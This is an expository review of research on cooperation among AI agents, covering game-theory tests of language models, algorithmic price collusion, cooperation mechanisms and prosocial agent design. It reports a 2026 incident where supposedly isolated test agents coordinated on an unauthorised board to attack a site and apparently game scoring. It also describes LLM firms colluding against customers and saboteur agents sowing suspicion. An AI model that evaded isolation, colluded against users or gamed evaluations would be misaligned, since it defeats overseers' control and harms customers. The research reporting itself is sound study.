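Some of these differences may come from how a model interprets the question. Li and Shirado called the choices "Option A" and "Option B", but a model can often recognise a famous game anyway. One transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) begins with a model calling its task a "classic game theory scenario" and naming the public goods game. The model then states that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. A model trained on textbooks may treat the game as an exam question and try to give the textbook answer.

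The wording of a prompt affects how much models cooperate. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes the same prisoner's dilemma in two ways. In one version the player can "cooperate" or "defect", and in the other the player can cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". The payoffs are identical, and both versions tell the player to maximise its points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that moral wording of this kind consistently raised cooperation. Other cues also affect cooperation. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), a model's advice to cooperate depended more on what the prompt said about the community's norms than on what was at stake. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models cooperated more when told that the other player was similar to them, though the information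 had no effect on GPT. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation in a public goods game collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English.

There is also evidence that some models behave much the same way when a game is reworded. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models cooperated more than people do, even when the researchers renamed the choices blue and yellow. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about neighbours investing in a community project. Llama's contributions hardly changed, but the share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46% in a single run. The researchers concluded that the models' basic behaviour had survived the rewording, which is clearly true of Llama but only partly true of o1-mini.

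Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether models respond to the situation. They gave the models the same record of past rounds and said either that this was the last round or that another would almost certainly follow. A strategic player has less reason to cooperate in the last round. In the public goods game, the models apparently overlooked this, contributing at an average rate of 74% when told the round was the last and 73% when told to expect another. In a game about sharing a limited resource, however, their restraint was about 15 percentage points higher when they were told to expect another round.

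A disposition is a tendency that stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes. By that test, Llama has one in this game and many other models don't. Whether a model has a disposition matters less in practice, because a deployed assistant always has a prompt. If a company instructs its booking assistant to get the best possible result for the diner, the assistant is following its instructions when it defects.

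### Cooperating with people

Cooperation can also fail when nobody is tempted to defect. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and the score for every soup they deliver. Agents trained only with copies of themselves worked together extremely well but did much worse with human partners. Two copies can settle on a convention, such as always passing on the left, and an agent that relies on it loses time when a person doesn't follow it. The agents had also never needed to learn what to do when a partner hesitates or goes for the wrong pot.

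The obvious remedy is to train agents with human data. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human players, then trained an agent to work with that model. The agent did better with real people, which supports the view that agents need human data to learn about people.

Strouse and colleagues then achieved more without any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), they trained a range of agents by self-play and kept copies of each from early, middle and late in its training, so the copies varied in skill. A new agent that learned to work with all of them scored higher with people than one trained with a partner that imitated human play, and people preferred it. Training with varied partners improved the results, as it did for Weis and colleagues, even though Strouse's group studied a shared goal and Weis's a conflict. But all the players in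 the kitchen game want the soup delivered, and skill at fitting in with a partner gives no protection against an agent that gains by letting the partner down.

### Cooperation that people don't want

Two shops that keep their prices high are in a social dilemma. Either could win customers by undercutting the other, but both lose in a price war. Their customers would much prefer that they defect by cutting prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a running estimate of how much profit each price would bring, given the prices both programs had charged in the previous period. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

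The pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. In the main experiments, their profits rose above the competitive level by roughly 70 to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices rose again over the following periods. This resembles the reciprocity that Foerster and colleagues' normal learners failed to find, so whether simple learners cooperate depends a good deal on the learning method.

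Later work questioned how far the result extends. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, far longer than most shops could wait. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) showed that prices came much closer to the competitive level if a program also calculated what it would have earned at prices it hadn't charged. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argued that high prices can arise because programs stop experimenting too early to learn that undercutting is profitable. On that account, the high prices reflect incomplete learning more than cooperation, and a better learner would lower its prices.

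Language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices, and that small, innocent-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high those prices were. A shop owner who wrote such an instruction might never know it affected prices.

Agents have recently cooperated outside pricing too. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, as the previous section mentioned. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test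 would be scored. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found the agents had divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others coordinating the group.

One agent doubted whether it should run an experiment that would use up its remaining time and end its own attempt at the task. Other agents kept urging it to go ahead, and it did. Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three possible explanations. The agent may have given in because its training had made it agreeable. It may have followed the many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. Or developers may have trained such agents in groups and rewarded them for a shared result, so that an agent gained reward when its sacrifice helped the group.

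Rubin calls these hypotheses, and the incident alone doesn't show which is correct, but they predict different behavior. An agent that is merely agreeable should keep working on its own task unless someone presses it to help, while one trained on a shared reward should volunteer. What a developer should do also depends on the cause. Making agents harder to persuade would address agreeableness, but agents that had learned to value the group's success would still help one another, even if the people running the test didn't want them to.

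## How well mechanisms sustain cooperation

In the restaurant game, two assistants that care only about their own points both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each by cooperating. Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each make mutual cooperation stable without requiring an assistant to care about anyone else or removing its option to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this game and three others, first without any mechanism and then with each one in turn, so we can compare what the mechanisms make possible with what the models do.

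### The mechanisms on the standard payoffs

Suppose the assistants meet repeatedly, and after every meeting there is a chance δ of another. Assistant B cooperates until A defects once, and from then on B always defects. If A always cooperates, its expected total is:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

If A defects now, it gets 3 points once and 1 point at every later meeting:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

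Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, A expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. This cooperation also requires that the assistants not know which meeting will be the last. If they knew, both would defect at that meeting regardless of what had happened earlier, so B could not deter A at the meeting before by threatening to defect later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first.

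This threat works only if the same two assistants meet again. Reputation extends it to strangers, who can look up A's record before they deal with it. If every new partner refuses to cooperate with a cheat, A faces the same trade-off as before. But records can be hard to interpret. If A's record shows that it defected against B, A may have cheated B, or it may have been punishing B for cheating somebody else. A stranger who can't tell may punish A for enforcing the rule, which gives assistants a reason to leave enforcement to others. One solution is to hold a defection against A only if B was in good standing at the time. The stranger then also needs B's record and the records of B's earlier partners.

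A mediator is a third party, such as a program run by the booking platform, that acts for any assistant that delegates its decision. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. In this case, it cooperates for both assistants if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an assistant that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates without delegating | B defects without delegating |
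|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when B delegates too. This holds even if the two assistants will never meet again.

With a contract, the assistants agree to payments that depend on what they do. Suppose an assistant that defects alone must pay t points to the one that cooperated. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So if t is more than 1, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. Unlike a fine, the payment goes to the other assistant, so no points leave the game. But the parties need something they can pay with, and money may not make up for losing a table on a wedding anniversary.

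Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If B defects at every meeting whatever its partner has done, A gains nothing by cooperating, with or without a public record. If B defects without delegating, A gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects. If B refuses the contract, A's acceptance has no effect. If all the agents start out defecting, none has a reason to stop on its own, so we can't predict from game theory alone whether language models will find the better outcome.

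### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran Gemini with and without reasoning and counted these as two models. They tried every combination of models as players and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. To disguise the games, they left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels. They told each model to maximise its own total points.

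One of the four dilemmas was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the restaurant payoffs. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, until both charge $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business owner, who quadruples it and then shares the proceeds or keeps them.

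For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and the models saw the results of the last three rounds. That record is long enough to deter a selfish player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment. For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract. The models then voted, and only the winning proposal was available in the game.

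In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not simulated |
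| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not simulated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers got the figure of 0.07 after telling the models to pursue their own points, which a player does in these games by defecting. Almost none of the models' written reasoning mentioned trust or the group's welfare. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The instruction is reasonable in a test of mechanisms, because an operator who can't rely on agents being kind needs to know what happens when they aren't. But these results don't show how much an ordinary assistant would cooperate unprompted, or how much a mechanism would add to that.

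Repetition brought agents close to full cooperation in the trust game but only a third of the way there in the public goods game. With three players, an agent that stops contributing in order to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. Several models also defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, when there was no earlier defection to punish.

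Reputation did worst, and the models had particular trouble interpreting the records. Their reasoning expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record at all, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Models that saw the longer record also cooperated less, although in theory it should help them distinguish a cheat from someone who punished a cheat. Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have become clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. He also stresses that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, so a better-designed reputation system might rank higher.

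Contracts and mediation require less of the agents. After the vote, a model only had to work out its best move under one stated rule, and a single well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. But the models still had to understand the rule. Under mediation, the average score was 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning and 0.24 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice, then chose at random to stay unpredictable. So even with the structure in place, results vary widely between models and depend partly on what a model has learned.

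More structure can also be less effective. The researchers added a Stag Hunt, in which the players only need confidence in one another. Both versions of reputation raised the average to at least 4.89 out of 5 points, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. Contracts raised it only to 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to choose the better option.

Contracts can also shift points from one agent to another. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. The margins of error were wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A group can therefore do well on average while one user's assistant loses points to the others.

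### Selection among models

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated much, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. In an earlier example, the share of cooperative booking assistants likewise shrank every round. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead made nearly every outcome cooperative. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation because partners changed constantly, leaving no fixed match-ups to calculate from.

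With the mechanism in place, competition may not make agents ruthless, because users who pick the assistants that earn the most may end up with cooperative ones. The result for repetition is especially encouraging because repetition requires no mediator and no one to enforce payments.

However, the simulation started with equal shares of six existing models, several of which already cooperated under the mechanisms. A population in which every agent defects at the start could stay that way, since universal defection is also an equilibrium. The simulation also couldn't introduce a new agent built to exploit the others, and a company with money at stake might well develop one.

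### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested mechanisms in a setting closer to commerce, a simulated market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that ran for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each good it needed came out 4 points ahead. But an agent that received an offer could take the goods and give nothing in return.

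The researchers told the agents to care only about their own points. From round 51 they added programs that always cheated: 4 at first, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when nearly half the traders were cheats. All the agents could send messages, and each condition except one added a single mechanism. The score is the honest agents' average total over the 200 rounds.

| Added to communication | How it works | Score |
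|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator carries out the trade if both sides delegate it | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator | A program warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 1288 |
| Nothing | Messages only | 1209 |
| Contracts | Two agents can agree on a 6-point penalty for failing to deliver | 1130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1105 |
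| Courts | A victim can pay 1 point to file a complaint | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Mediation came first by a clear margin, and its score rose from each quarter of the run to the next even as more cheats arrived. Delegating cost nothing and took one step, and once both sides had delegated, neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for about 58% of their trades. Ng and Shen report no defections in the other trades and think the option of mediation deterred cheating there too.

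Contracts did much worse in the market than in Tewolde and colleagues' games, probably because they worked differently. In those games, the models voted on one contract and then decided whether to accept it. In the market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and let 725 expire. They broke 21% of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The market completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. Honest agents had to go through the extra steps too, although many would have delivered without a contract.

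Every agent started with a perfect trust score of 1.0, and each trade moved the score only a tenth of the way towards 1 for honesty or 0 for cheating. A new cheat therefore looked as trustworthy as the best trader in the market, and still scored 0.73 after cheating three times. The scores seem to have been more useful in the rewiring condition, where agents could use them to choose their partners and the market did better than with messages alone. Ng and Shen cite an earlier system, RepuNet, in which letting agents cut links with defectors helped raise cooperation in public goods games from 19% to 85%.

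Ng and Shen think sanctions failed because punishing a cheat is itself a social dilemma, so each agent left it to somebody else. They also think the filing fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from using the courts. Underuse could explain why the two mechanisms didn't help, but not why they did harm. If nobody had used them, the market should have done about as well as with messages alone. But even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, it scored 206 with courts and 189 with sanctions, compared with 318 with messages alone. The agents may have wasted points on complaints and punishments, as the high-effort o3-mini agents did in the public goods game.

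The condition with messages alone also had some built-in structure. Agents traded with the same seven to nine neighbours throughout, unless they could rewire the network, and they could see how each partner had behaved in the past. The study therefore mostly measured what other mechanisms add to repeated trading. That structure may be why the market kept working without any formal mechanism, even when nearly half the traders were cheats.

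Each condition ran only once, and another part of the study suggests how much chance could affect a single run's score. Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market under mediation. The honest agents' score rose by 14% with the first version of those instructions and fell by 13% with the sixth, the most damaging. Ng and Shen think the first saboteurs accidentally helped by giving honest agents more partners to trade with, but chance could also produce differences of this size. I trust the large gap between mediation and sanctions more than the ranking of contracts, reputation and messages alone, whose scores lie within 104 points of each other.

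The most damaging saboteurs mentioned a real trade that the listener could verify, then added a claim about motives that the listener had no way to check. For example, one saboteur told an agent that its partner had been honest but was saving its best prices for someone else. A public record offers little protection against this tactic. Honest agents then traded less with one another, by more than a quarter in rounds 51 to 100. Mediation guaranteed the trades that still took place, but it couldn't restore those that suspicion had prevented.

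### A written ban and an enforced one

Sometimes the aim is to stop agents from cooperating at their customers' expense. In a companion experiment, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the public rules from *Institutional AI*, with automatic detection and penalties, on two firms run by language models. Each round, the firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. They could compete in both goods or divide the market so that each dominated one. Earlier work had found that language models often divide such a market without being told to or exchanging messages.

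The researchers compared firms under no governance, firms whose prompts included a ban on collusion, and firms under enforced rules. They ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
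|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It reduced collusion between the Grok firms, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. This result doesn't tell us much about written principles in general, because the researchers only put the ban in a prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on written principles, which may have a stronger effect than prompting.

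Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. A firm that seemed to be dividing the market first got a warning. If it continued, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and it could eventually face suspension. The rules didn't deter every firm in advance, although a large enough expected penalty should deter a selfish firm, as with the fines in the restaurant game. The system issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, nearly five per run, so firms often learned about the rules by breaking them.

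The automatic fines worked much better than the courts and sanctions in Ng and Shen's market. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it afterwards, but their automatic regulator also punished offenders afterwards, and it scored higher than messages alone. The more important difference may be whether the agents have to fund enforcement themselves. In both experiments, punishment seems to have helped when a program imposed it for free. It failed when selfish agents had to spend their own points on it.

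We can't be sure how much customers gained. The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each good, and the enforcement program checked for the same signs. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping output low, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Average total profits were 16% lower than without governance, but fines account for some of that drop, so it doesn't show that prices became more competitive.

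The firms under enforced rules also got more information than the others. Every round, they received a notice of what the program was monitoring, whether they were under review and how to regain good standing. The firms with the written ban saw the same text every round. A condition with the notices but without the fines would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

### Runs on a simulated bank

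A bank run can happen even when nobody is tempted to cheat. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors. A depositor who stays until the end gets 1.114 for each unit deposited if the bank survives, while one who withdraws gets 1. Staying is therefore the better choice if everyone else stays. But the bank has little cash and has to sell long-term assets at a loss to pay for withdrawals, so a depositor who expects others to leave has good reason to leave first. This resembles the Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

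The researchers also simulated a borrower whose lenders can demand repayment or extend their loans, and a crowdfunding project that needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. They tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran each situation five times per model. All the agents in a run used the same model. Without a mechanism, the bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower defaulted in 83%, although both would have survived if everyone had stayed.

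Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises that the simulation enforced. In the first version, the bank, borrower or project founder paid agents to commit. In the second, it asked them to commit without payment. In the third, the depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition. Agents could leave the unpaid agreements and the coalitions after giving notice.

| Successful runs | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
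|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays everyone | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

All three mechanisms helped on average, but which one worked best depended on the situation. Paying for commitments worked less well for the bank than asking for them, partly because every promised payment added to the bank's debts. The bank therefore made few offers, and fewer depositors committed.

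Timing seems to matter more than payment. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds in the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed at most 10%. This comparison doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, because agents that were more confident for other reasons may also have committed earlier. But even depositors who hadn't committed estimated their chance of withdrawing in a given round at about 20% with coalitions, while without a mechanism that estimate rose towards 53%.

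Results differed as much between models as between mechanisms. DeepSeek's bank survived all five runs without a mechanism. Claude's failed every time without one and survived every time with a coalition. The two GPT-5.6 models saved the bank in only one of their ten runs with coalitions. A mechanism that works for most models can do almost nothing for others, as with GPT-4o and the mediator.

The bank's setup may have made runs more likely. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. By the study's figures, the bank becomes insolvent once about nine of the fifteen deposits are withdrawn. If every depositor stated a 7% chance in each of the twelve rounds, about nine would have withdrawn by the end, so mild caution could be enough to make the bank insolvent. The prompt also reminded depositors that heavy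 withdrawals may indicate higher risk.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of information. Depositors without a mechanism couldn't communicate and saw only the bank's overall position at the end of the previous round, while those with one could also learn how much money others had promised to leave in. One Claude depositor that hadn't made a commitment put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the certified total of other depositors' commitments and the absence of withdrawals. It might have been just as willing to stay after seeing an accurate but non-binding report of the others' intentions.

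## Whether mechanisms are enough and whether agents can make their own

The mechanisms that worked best in the previous section acted on things a program could check, such as whether both traders had delegated or how much each firm produced. A booking platform can count the tables an assistant holds, but it can't easily check whether the assistant was honest about how likely its diner is to turn up. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that gaps like this limit what any mechanism can achieve among selfish agents, so designers also have to build agents that care about one another's welfare.

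### What a contract can't tell apart

Their model starts from incomplete contracts, which an earlier section described as an account of alignment. The world can be in any of several situations, each with a known probability. A contract can't distinguish all of them, so it groups them and applies one rule to each group. This does no harm if the same actions are best in every situation in a group.

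Suppose, though, that a contract has one rule about cancelling for all Friday evenings. On most Fridays, the assistants should keep their bookings. On the rare Friday when a train strike strands many diners, they should cancel early so that the restaurants can seat people who live nearby. If nobody thought of strikes when writing the contract, or nobody can prove that a particular diner was stranded, any single rule will be wrong on one kind of Friday. A selfish assistant that gains nothing by cancelling will leave its table empty during a strike.

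The theorem assumes that, for every contract the designer could write, there is some chance that the best outcome for the group won't be a Nash equilibrium among selfish agents. Even the best equilibrium then falls short on average, by at least the probability of the rarest situation multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best outcome. If the rarest situation is a strike that happens on one Friday in ten, and the smallest loss is 2 points, the average loss is at least 0.2 points per Friday.

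The proof assumes that selfish agents will miss the best outcome in some situation, and it follows almost at once that they lose something on average. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent defected, so no penalty can depend on the difference. In the other, the designer can prove the defection, but the agent gains more from it than the largest available penalty takes away. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply where a contract can cover everything or penalties have no limit.

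Economists have debated how much it matters when a contract is incomplete. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events may still do as well as they would with a complete contract, if they can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Critics doubt that real parties, with limited time and foresight, can meet those conditions.

### How much an agent has to care

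In the restaurant game, an assistant that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other assistant 2, whatever the other does. If it adds w times the other's payoff to its own, cooperating changes its total by 2w − 1. Cooperation is therefore its dominant action when w is greater than 1/2, even without a contract, a record of past conduct or anyone watching.

In Huang and colleagues' model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff, which includes its own. This is equivalent to w = λ / (1 + λ), so the threshold in the restaurant game is λ = 1. An agent that cares only about the total has w = 1.

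Agents with enough of this concern can close the gap that contracts leave. An assistant that cares about the restaurant and the people nearby has a reason to cancel on the night of the strike, even though no rule requires it to. But the proof also requires that agents know which situation they are in and which actions would be best for everyone. An assistant that hasn't heard about the strike will leave the table empty however much it cares. Agents therefore still need to learn about people from data.

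According to another theorem, if selfish agents already have an equilibrium that is best for the group, it remains an equilibrium when they are all given the same concern for others. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach that equilibrium. Researchers have also proved that similar altruism can do harm in some models of traffic, where the best route depends on which routes other drivers take.

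### Tests with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues gave pairs of language models a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player also chose between high and low effort. A contract could refer to the choice to cooperate or defect, but not to effort. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated a written agreement that nobody enforced, and some negotiated one that a program enforced. The researchers told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the pair's total payoff, and gave a third group no instruction about motives. The table shows how often the pairs reached the highest total payoff, averaged over five models.

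| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish models cooperated about 82% of the time, but they often put in low effort, which the contract couldn't forbid. In a version where models couldn't choose their effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial models under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory well, because the selfish models did most of their damage in ways the contract didn't cover.

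The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. These models were given the payoffs and told to maximise the total, so their near-perfect scores mainly show that they can follow such an instruction. If developers instead trained a model to care about the total, that concern might be less reliable under pressure.

The results in the middle column are more surprising. Models with no instruction about motives reached the best outcome only 9% of the time on their own, but an unenforced agreement raised the rate to 89%, and enforcing it didn't raise the rate further. The models even put in high effort, though the agreement couldn't mention effort. This makes it harder to argue that designers have to build in concern for others, since a promise worked nearly as well. However, the researchers' example prompt includes an instruction to honour the commitment, so some of this good behaviour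 may have been obedience.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gives to the total when it has no contract and no instruction about motives. The estimate was close to zero for four of the five models, and even the top of their error range corresponds to a w of about 0.26, below the 1/2 that the restaurant game requires. The exception was GPT-4o, at about 0.8 or more. It was the oldest model and the only one that didn't reason before answering. In CoopEval, it was also the only model that still cooperated much without a mechanism.

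In a longer test, five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The stock doubled every month, up to that limit. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the lake stayed full and the group could catch 600 tons in a year. Averaged over all contract conditions, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups with no prosocial agents, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons.

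Enforced contracts didn't increase the catch. With steady regrowth, groups caught about 28 tons less with them than with no contract, because they set their limits far too low and mostly left them in place. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each fisher to 1.5 tons a month until the lake was three-quarters full. While an inefficient contract was in force, the agents renegotiated in only 12% of rounds. Caring about the group didn't prevent such mistakes. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and enforced contracts, every lake survived, but the agents caught hardly anything in three runs.

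### Whether prosocial agents survive

An assistant with a w above 1/2 cooperates with everyone, including assistants that exploit it. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can empty the lake, and that it gains most when no other agent does the same.

Exploitation and extinction are separate risks for prosocial assistants in the restaurant example. Suppose a share s of the assistants are prosocial, with a w above 1/2, the rest are selfish, and they meet at random. Counting only the tables its own diner gets, a prosocial assistant scores 2s on average and a selfish one scores 1 + 2s. Once more than half the assistants are prosocial, each prosocial assistant averages more than the single point it would get if everyone defected, even though the selfish ones exploit it. But the selfish ones always average a point more, so selection of the kind described earlier will gradually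 remove the prosocial ones.

Adding prosocial assistants raises cooperation only in proportion to their number, because each one cooperates without giving the others a reason to change their behavior. An assistant that plays tit-for-tat can raise cooperation further, because a selfish partner that meets it again gains by cooperating.

Selection can favour prosocial assistants if they mostly deal with one another. Suppose an assistant meets one of its own kind with probability a, and otherwise meets a random partner. Prosocial assistants then earn 2a − 1 points more than selfish ones, so they do better when a is above 1/2. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could bring about such meetings by inspecting one another's code for a prosocial goal before working together. In their experiments the goal was a line in the prompt, which is easy to check but also easy for an owner to delete afterwards.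 A goal trained into a model's weights would be harder to check.

The mechanisms described in the previous section offer another kind of protection. In CoopEval, selection favoured cooperation once agents could interact repeatedly, use a mediator or make contracts. Prosocial agents may therefore need such mechanisms to survive, even if these agents are also needed to cover what the mechanisms miss.

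In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue against making agents prosocial in this sense. They point out that someone who gives an assistant her bank details doesn't want it to donate her money, however good the cause. An assistant with a w of 0.6 would give up one of its user's points whenever somebody else gained more than about 1.7. They think an agent should put its user first and cooperate only when both sides benefit, using contracts to make cooperation safe.

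### Contracts that agents negotiate

Wyse and colleagues tested whether agents could write such contracts for themselves. Two agents had to cross a small board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each move. Apart from two green chips for the start and the goal, one agent held only red chips and the other only blue. Each earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it had left. An agent could promise to spend a chip on one of its partner's later moves, but it didn't have to keep the promise. Six models played copies of themselves on 80 boards, and without a contract they failed to keep about a third of their promises on average. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

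The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the result into a list of who would pay for which square. If both agents accepted the list, the game made the payments automatically. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with such a contract, compared with 61% without one.

A looser version, which left the agreement in ordinary language, did worse than having no contract, at 46%. A judge model read the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next move. In both versions, the agents had arranged payment for about 2.6 of the four squares they needed between them. With the ordinary-language contract, they made fewer extra trades to cover the rest, and when they turned down a trade, they nearly always cited the contract. An incomplete contract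 can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

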